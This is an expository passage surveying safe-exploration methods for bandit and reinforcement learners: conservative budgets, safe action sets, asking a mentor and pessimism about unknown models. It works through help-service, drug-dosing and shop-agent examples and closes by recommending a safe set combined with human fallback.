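### A budget for trials

Many companies already have a policy that works tolerably well. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment but cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its current revenue at any time. Its learner must satisfy

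$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{a_s}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t,$$

where $\mu_a$ is the expected reward of action $a$, $\mu_0$ is that of the company's default action, and $\alpha$ is the share the company is willing to lose.

The difference between the two sides is the learner's *budget*. Suppose the help service observes nothing about its users and $\alpha = 0.1$. Its default is the walk-through, which solves half of all problems. Each walk-through adds 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 to the budget. A short reply that nobody has tried might never work, so the service has to allow for it reducing the budget by 0.45. Nine walk-throughs build up that much, so the tenth user gets the short reply.

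Later trials do less harm, because the service can replace the assumed value of zero with the lower end of a confidence interval. If short replies succeed 60 per cent of the time and the results stay close to that average, a service using a 95 per cent interval can stop sending walk-throughs after about 290. Short replies would have solved about 29 more of those users' problems, and this loss does not grow however long the service runs.

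The algorithm of Wu and colleagues picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, works out the lowest plausible budget after taking it, and falls back on the default if that figure is negative. With high probability it never breaks the constraint, and its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of caution, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a price of that order in the worst case. A company that instead saved up the whole budget before its first trial would multiply its worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example.

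Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to contexts, with a baseline policy in place of a single default action. They prove that the learner falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times. In their simulations, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, while the conservative version never did. The constants in the proof are again large. The limit is about 45 million baseline rounds with two features, a weight vector no longer than 1, rating noise of 0.5, a baseline worth 0.5, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99 per cent confidence.

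A budget limits the company's total loss but doesn't protect any particular user. Over a million users, the help service could solve 50,000 fewer problems than it would under its default policy and still satisfy the constraint, even if all the users who lost out were novices. The budget could also allow the repair script that occasionally erases a user's files, because the constraint counts only the script's expected value. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that for agents that act over many steps, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, because the agent may have reached a situation in which even the baseline earns little.

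The budget check would work just as well if a greedy learner proposed the actions, as long as the confidence intervals were valid. But it would not fix lock-in, because a greedy learner that wrongly preferred the default would never try another action, even as its budget kept growing. Varied users could make it propose other actions, for the same reasons as before. Rounds that use the baseline may not help much, since Kazerouni and colleagues note that data from a baseline policy may cover only some directions.

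### A limit on every action

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the baseline constraint to each round separately, so a learner can't save up for a bad action. It can still experiment if actions are adjustable. The algorithm in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) begins by adding a small random change to the baseline action. If the baseline is worth 0.5, a random action might be worth −1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the mixture can be one-thirtieth random:

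$$\tfrac{29}{30}\times 0.5-\tfrac{1}{30}\times 1=0.45.$$

This suits a dose or a price, but nobody can send a thirtieth of a video.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, treat harm separately from reward. One unknown vector $\mu$ determines both the loss from an action $x$, which is $\mu^\top x$, and its harm, $\mu^\top Bx$, which must never exceed $c$. The learner knows $B$ and $c$, and proceeds as follows:

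1. For a fixed number of rounds, choose at random among actions that would be safe under every possible $\mu$. These are small changes from doing nothing, which is safe by assumption.
2. Use the results to work out which values of $\mu$ remain plausible.
3. Allow only actions that are safe under all of those values. This is the *safe set*.
4. Take the most promising action in the safe set, update the plausible values and repeat from step 3.

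With high probability, every action stays within the limit. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the best safe action lies below the limit by a known gap $\Delta$. If there is no gap, the bound weakens to order $T^{2/3}$, though *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* describes a modified algorithm that reaches $\sqrt T\log T$ in the same setting.

The random phase can be long. The formula gives about 97,000 random actions for two adjustable settings, noise of 0.5, an initial safe region half as wide as the full range, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds, and $\delta$, which sets the permitted chance of failure, at 5 per cent. Halving the gap quadruples that number.

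#### Why greedy learning can keep the safe set too small

Suppose a hospital's software sets the doses of two drugs, and the average severity of side effects must not exceed 1. A unit of drug A has a benefit of 1 and side effects of 1. A unit of drug B has a benefit of 2 and side effects of 1, but the software has only an upper bound of 4 for drug B's side effects.

The software can confirm only that a quarter of a unit of B is safe, and that dose has a benefit of 0.5. A full unit of A has a benefit of 1, so a greedy learner prescribes A to everyone. It never gets any data on B's side effects, so its safe set never grows, and patients never get the full unit of B that would do them twice as much good. An upper-confidence-bound learner would do the same, because its bonus applies only to benefits, which are already known.

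A few exploratory actions would solve the problem. If measurements of side effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, giving each of 16 patients a quarter of a unit of B would typically lower the upper limit on its side effects from 4 to about 2. Those patients would lose 8 points of benefit in total. Half a unit of B would then be safe and about as good as a unit of A. Once the limit falls slightly further, a greedy learner prescribes B, each result tightens the limit, and the dose rises towards a full unit.

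In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) describe a learner that first mixes a known safe action with exploratory ones to widen the safe set, the set of actions known to be safe, and then exploits greedily. Its expected regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$. In a simulation by Amani and colleagues, regret grew much faster when the learner skipped the random phase. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) found that the randomness of Thompson sampling widened the safe set better than upper confidence bounds did.

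Later work still relies on actions or policies known to be safe. The algorithm in *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) starts with random actions from a known safe set, so that the data vary in every direction. The algorithm in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) blends a known safe action with a candidate. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) assumes that the learner knows a strictly safe policy at the start.

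Varied patients could replace the exploratory actions here. Suppose a tenth of patients get a benefit of only 0.3 from a unit of A. A quarter of a unit of B is better for them and is already known to be safe, so a greedy learner prescribes it. After about 160 patients, 16 have had B, and the dose known to be safe has risen for everybody. No patient had a treatment that looked worse than another one known to be safe.

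This depends on B having the same side effects in both groups. If side effects depended on a patient's features, the software would have more weights to estimate, and data from one group might not show that the drug is safe for another. Variety also can't help if no dose of B is known to be safe at the start. The model of Amani and colleagues has no contexts, so their theorem can't be used to determine how much variation would be enough. Their limit applies to average harm, so it could allow a drug that is harmless to nearly everyone but occasionally fatal.

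### Asking a person

A learner that knows nothing about the harm of untried actions cannot start from a set of actions known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues let such a learner ask a *mentor* what the mentor would do in the current case. These answers are the learner's only feedback. The researchers measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

Occasional questions are provably not enough in general. In the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the run is long enough, even if the mentor never would. Suppose each context is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The range has 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one that carries a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 20,000, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help with the others. Over a million rounds, a learner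 that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, even though the contexts are spread evenly over the whole range.

The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor took in one case must be nearly as safe in a similar case. The learner predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers and takes that action only if the mentor has taken it in a similar enough case. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. Mistakes are then rare, and each carries little risk because the mentor took the same action in a similar case.

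As runs get longer, the share of rounds in which the system asks a question and the total extra risk both approach zero. In the later paper on irreversible harm, Plaut and colleagues prove that both shrink roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a case. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of a million rounds in which the learner asks |
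|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

The same percentages apply to the bound on extra risk, so the bound is very weak with ten features. The paper describes the rates as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features.

Its main achievement is to cover agents whose actions have lasting effects. In that setting, regret is the difference in reward between the agent and a mentor who started from the same position, and the proof shows that this regret is at most about $T$ times the extra risk. If the agent rarely changes what happens next in a way the mentor wouldn't have, it ends up in much the same situations and earns much the same reward.

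Varied contexts make the mentor easier to imitate. Suppose the mentor sends a walk-through to everyone below some level of experience, and the learner is unsure of the exact cutoff. An adversary could make the learner err repeatedly by choosing users near the cutoff. If users come from a spread-out distribution, few of them are that close to it. But a wider range of users also produces more unfamiliar cases, and one term in the bound on the number of questions grows with the $n$th power of that range, where $n$ is the number of features. With ten features, doubling the range multiplies this term by 1,024.

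The method requires the learner to recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which remains an open problem. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The method also makes the learner only about as safe as the mentor.

### Pessimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts on the worst model it still considers plausible, whereas a greedy learner acts on the model that best fits its data. The agent takes its models of the world in order of probability until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

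Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose the agent that runs a small shop has never emailed the customer list to anyone. A model can then fit every past observation and still predict zero reward forever after the list is sent. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep that model among the plausible ones, the agent avoids sending the list, even if a supplier would reply with a discount and nobody has told the agent that customer lists are confidential.

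If $w_E$ is the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster after event $E$, the chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ = 0.001, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999 to keep this below 1 per cent. The theorem covers events that a program can detect within given time and memory limits, and it requires the true model to be among those the agent considers.

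The same reasoning makes the agent reluctant to try harmless new things, such as ordering from a new supplier. The mentor has to place such an order first, and once the shop has kept earning afterwards, the agent can place one too. A period in which the mentor is in control and handles varied cases would therefore give the agent more precedents. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it defers goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter don't show how quickly either happens. The agent is also, in general, impossible to compute in practice.

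They also point out that a human supervisor who only watches may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never take those actions. This is a reason to let the supervisor choose the action instead of approving the learner's choice.

### Where the first data come from

Each of these methods works better if the learner starts with data, and a greedy learner with separate weights for each action needs initial data anyway. Kazerouni and colleagues describe two ways to learn before release. A company with a lot of data, as in online marketing, can learn directly from its logs. If data are scarce but people understand the system well, the company can build a simulator and learn from that.

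Learning from logs puts nobody at new risk, but logs cover only what the old policy did. Logs of a mentor's choices are more useful to a learner that asks for help, because it can learn from them some of what it would otherwise have to ask. Plaut and colleagues expect that such data could improve their rates significantly.

In a simulator, a learner can erase files or empty accounts without hurting anyone. But it learns only about the harms the simulator's builders included.

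A small supervised trial can fill the gaps in the logs, and the company can choose who takes part. Suppose the help service wants to know how the value of a walk-through depends on experience, and can test 20 users. With ten of the least experienced users and ten of the most experienced, the standard error of each weight is 0.11. With 20 users who all have $z$ above 0.8, the standard error in the least certain direction is about 2.6. A trial of similar volunteers would therefore be a poor warm start.

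As with the repair script, a clean record is weak evidence against rare harm. Even if a service harms none of the 300 participants in a trial, it could plausibly harm nearly 10,000 of a million users.

### Combining the methods

| Method | What it limits | What it needs beforehand | Main price | What varied contexts add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (Wu and colleagues; Kazerouni and colleagues) | Total reward lost against a baseline | An acceptable baseline | Extra rounds on the baseline | Reasons for a greedy learner to propose different actions |
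| Safe set (Amani and colleagues; Khezeli and Bitar) | Average harm of each action | A safe action and a correct model of harm | Exploratory actions, and a cautious choice at first | Cases in which an informative safe action looks best |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Extra risk compared with a mentor | A safe mentor and a way to recognise unfamiliar cases | Very many questions | A policy that is easier to imitate, but more unfamiliar cases |
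| Pessimism (Cohen and Hutter) | Events without precedent | A mentor and a set of models that includes the truth | Impractical computation | More precedents |
| Supervised trial | Who bears the first risks | Participants and supervision | The cost to the participants | Data in more directions |

For a deployed system, the results best support a greedy learner that chooses only from a safe set of actions and leaves the remaining cases to a person. The help service could start with a supervised trial of each reply, then send whichever reply looks best among those whose worst plausible harm is within the limit. A support worker would decide if no reply qualifies or if the user is unlike anyone in the data.

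The company would still need a test like that of Greedy-First. The safe set removes actions for some users, often those the service has the least data on, so the data can be much less varied than the traffic. When the test fails, the service should not assign trials at random, as Greedy-First does. It could limit trials to replies in the safe set, or send some of those cases to the support worker. If support workers sometimes send a walk-through where the service wouldn't, the ratings provide data that the service's own choices would never have produced, and users still get a reply that somebody judged best for them.

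The limit on average harm still applies when the learner chooses greedily inside a safe set, because the confidence intervals behind it hold for any way of choosing actions. The proofs that bound regret for greedy learning no longer apply once the safe set excludes some actions, because they assume that the learner may take whichever action looks best.

The model of harm is the weakest part. If no recorded feature distinguishes the reply that wipes users' settings from safe replies, the service will treat it as safe and send it without a support worker seeing it first.
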